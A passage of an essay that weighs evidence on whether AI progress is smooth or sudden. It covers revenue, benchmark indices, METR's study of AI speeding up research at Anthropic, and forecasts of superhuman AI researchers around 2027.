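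This conclusion follows from the premise more directly than the others because it needs no theory about the shape of progress. But it is only as strong as step 3. If evolution selected our ancestors for learning from one another, it gave them much of what science requires. The clever crow would also need training in science, and so far developers can best provide that training where a computer can check the answer.

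Bensinger leaves open whether progress will come from a few discoveries that suddenly let people make much better use of the computing they already have, or from many smaller ones. Each smaller discovery would have its own spurt and slowdown, but together they would look like smooth progress from a distance.

### The record since 2021

When Yudkowsky and Christiano had their exchange, GPT-3 was one of the most advanced language models. The five years since allow a partial test.

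People already pay a great deal for AI that falls well short of AGI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. By November, Dwarkesh Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Even so, the spending favours Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky had doubted that shallower systems would get past regulation and public reluctance in time to have a huge economic effect.

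Christiano's own test is much stricter. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and growth has not come close to that. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. Growth so far is compatible with both predictions.

The capability indices show no large jump. Epoch AI's index rose by 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, and Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, or about 18 points a year. At that rate, Fable's five-point improvement on the previous record equals three or four months of progress, far less than ten years. This fits Christiano's view and the low base rate equally well. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects the important change to come later.

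Progress on the index has been faster since about mid-2024, when developers were turning to reasoning models. One could call this a small change with wide effects, since it improved performance in mathematics, science and programming together. But progress sped up without a sudden jump, and people used each of the models along the way, so the episode doesn't strongly favour either side.

The closest thing to a leap came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where the best score under the standard harness rose from less than 1% in the spring to 81% in November. The chimpanzee argument is about the ability to learn new tasks, so this result is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than any index. Even here, several models scored in between, and the scoring rule exaggerates the later gains.

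AI's record in mathematics supports Bensinger. AI has solved famous open problems in the field, while the two highest-ranked public models could not do Epoch AI's office work to the standard Epoch expects of its staff, so asking whether such systems have reached "human level" is not very useful.

Forecasters' past errors favour none of the four conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But people can fail to predict even a perfectly smooth trend. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone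 at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%.

### Smooth on which scale?

All this assumes that we can measure how much better one model is than another. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that we can't. Each extra degree on a thermometer means about the same amount of extra heat, but AI capability has no comparable scale. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but nobody knows whether a rise from 40% to 50% is as large an improvement as one from 80% to 90%.

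The same AI progress can look like an explosion on one valid scale and a fairly straight line on another. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. In minutes, the increase (426) was larger than all the AI progress before it (293). In doublings, it was only about 1.3, which is an ordinary step on an exponential trend.

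Epoch AI's index has the same problem, though less obviously. The distances between models depend on an assumption about how scores rise with capability, and other assumptions fit the data nearly as well. In the original version, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people found the earlier one more impressive.

Even the acceleration since 2024 may be partly an artefact of the tests. Around that time, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. By the essay's calculations, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the same real improvement could produce a larger rise in scores. METR's tests have a similar break, where very short tasks give way to longer ones. The two measures may therefore show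 the same acceleration because they have the same flaw. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration would look much the same.

Epoch AI designed its method partly to detect AI speeding up its own development. In simulations, the method could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But the simulated models were assigned a true capability, so the simulations can't show whether the scale is right for real models.

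Stretching or squeezing the axis doesn't change the order in which models appeared, or the fact that people found the weaker ones useful. Christiano's prediction that weaker systems would matter first doesn't depend on the scale either, so the record supports it better than it supports "smooth" progress.

The essay suggests that money is the least bad measure, because it at least measures something people care about. Even money can change independently of ability. Some programmers say they no longer write code by hand, yet time horizons stayed on their usual trend during this change. That supports the more modest part of Yudkowsky's reply, that steady gains in ability can have sudden effects.

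### AI's part in AI research

The evidence that has moved forecasters most in recent weeks comes from a METR study of Anthropic and has little to do with evolution. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Across all developers the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

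Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing for training. If the two normally contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and multiply each other, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for the increase in labour is four to nine times,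 and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds such numbers implausible. Tadepalli calculates that a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, it could have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI.

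The OpenAI survey is the better evidence, because people find it much harder to say which colleagues they would part with than to say "ten times faster". But it concerns a different company and compares the latest AI with an older model, not with no AI.

This kind of feedback loop is not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. If the steps become fast enough, people outside the companies may not notice the difference. AI Impacts was sceptical in 2020, because such loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. The loop fits Christiano's expectation that weaker AI would matter before stronger AI. But it would work the same way if evolution had always selected for generality, so it is not evidence about what the premise implies.

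### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

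Their largest single reason was METR's report, from which they estimated that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
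| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Adjust the group's full model to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods extend recent trends or model the automation of research. None of them uses the chimpanzee comparison, so a reader who rejects every step of the argument from apes could still accept the forecasts. However, the forecasts are not independent of one another, because several depend on information from one company.

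Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. This is consistent with his earlier arguments, since he always thought continuous progress could be very fast.

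The argument from chimpanzees may still matter for one stage of these forecasts, the stage between a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that has mastered everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, so its report is no evidence that this stage would be short. Other fields may need data that even a superhuman AI could collect only slowly. The stage could be short if skill at AI research carries over to other fields, as the skills of early toolmakers eventually carried over to nuclear engineering, but it could take many years if each field needs its own training.
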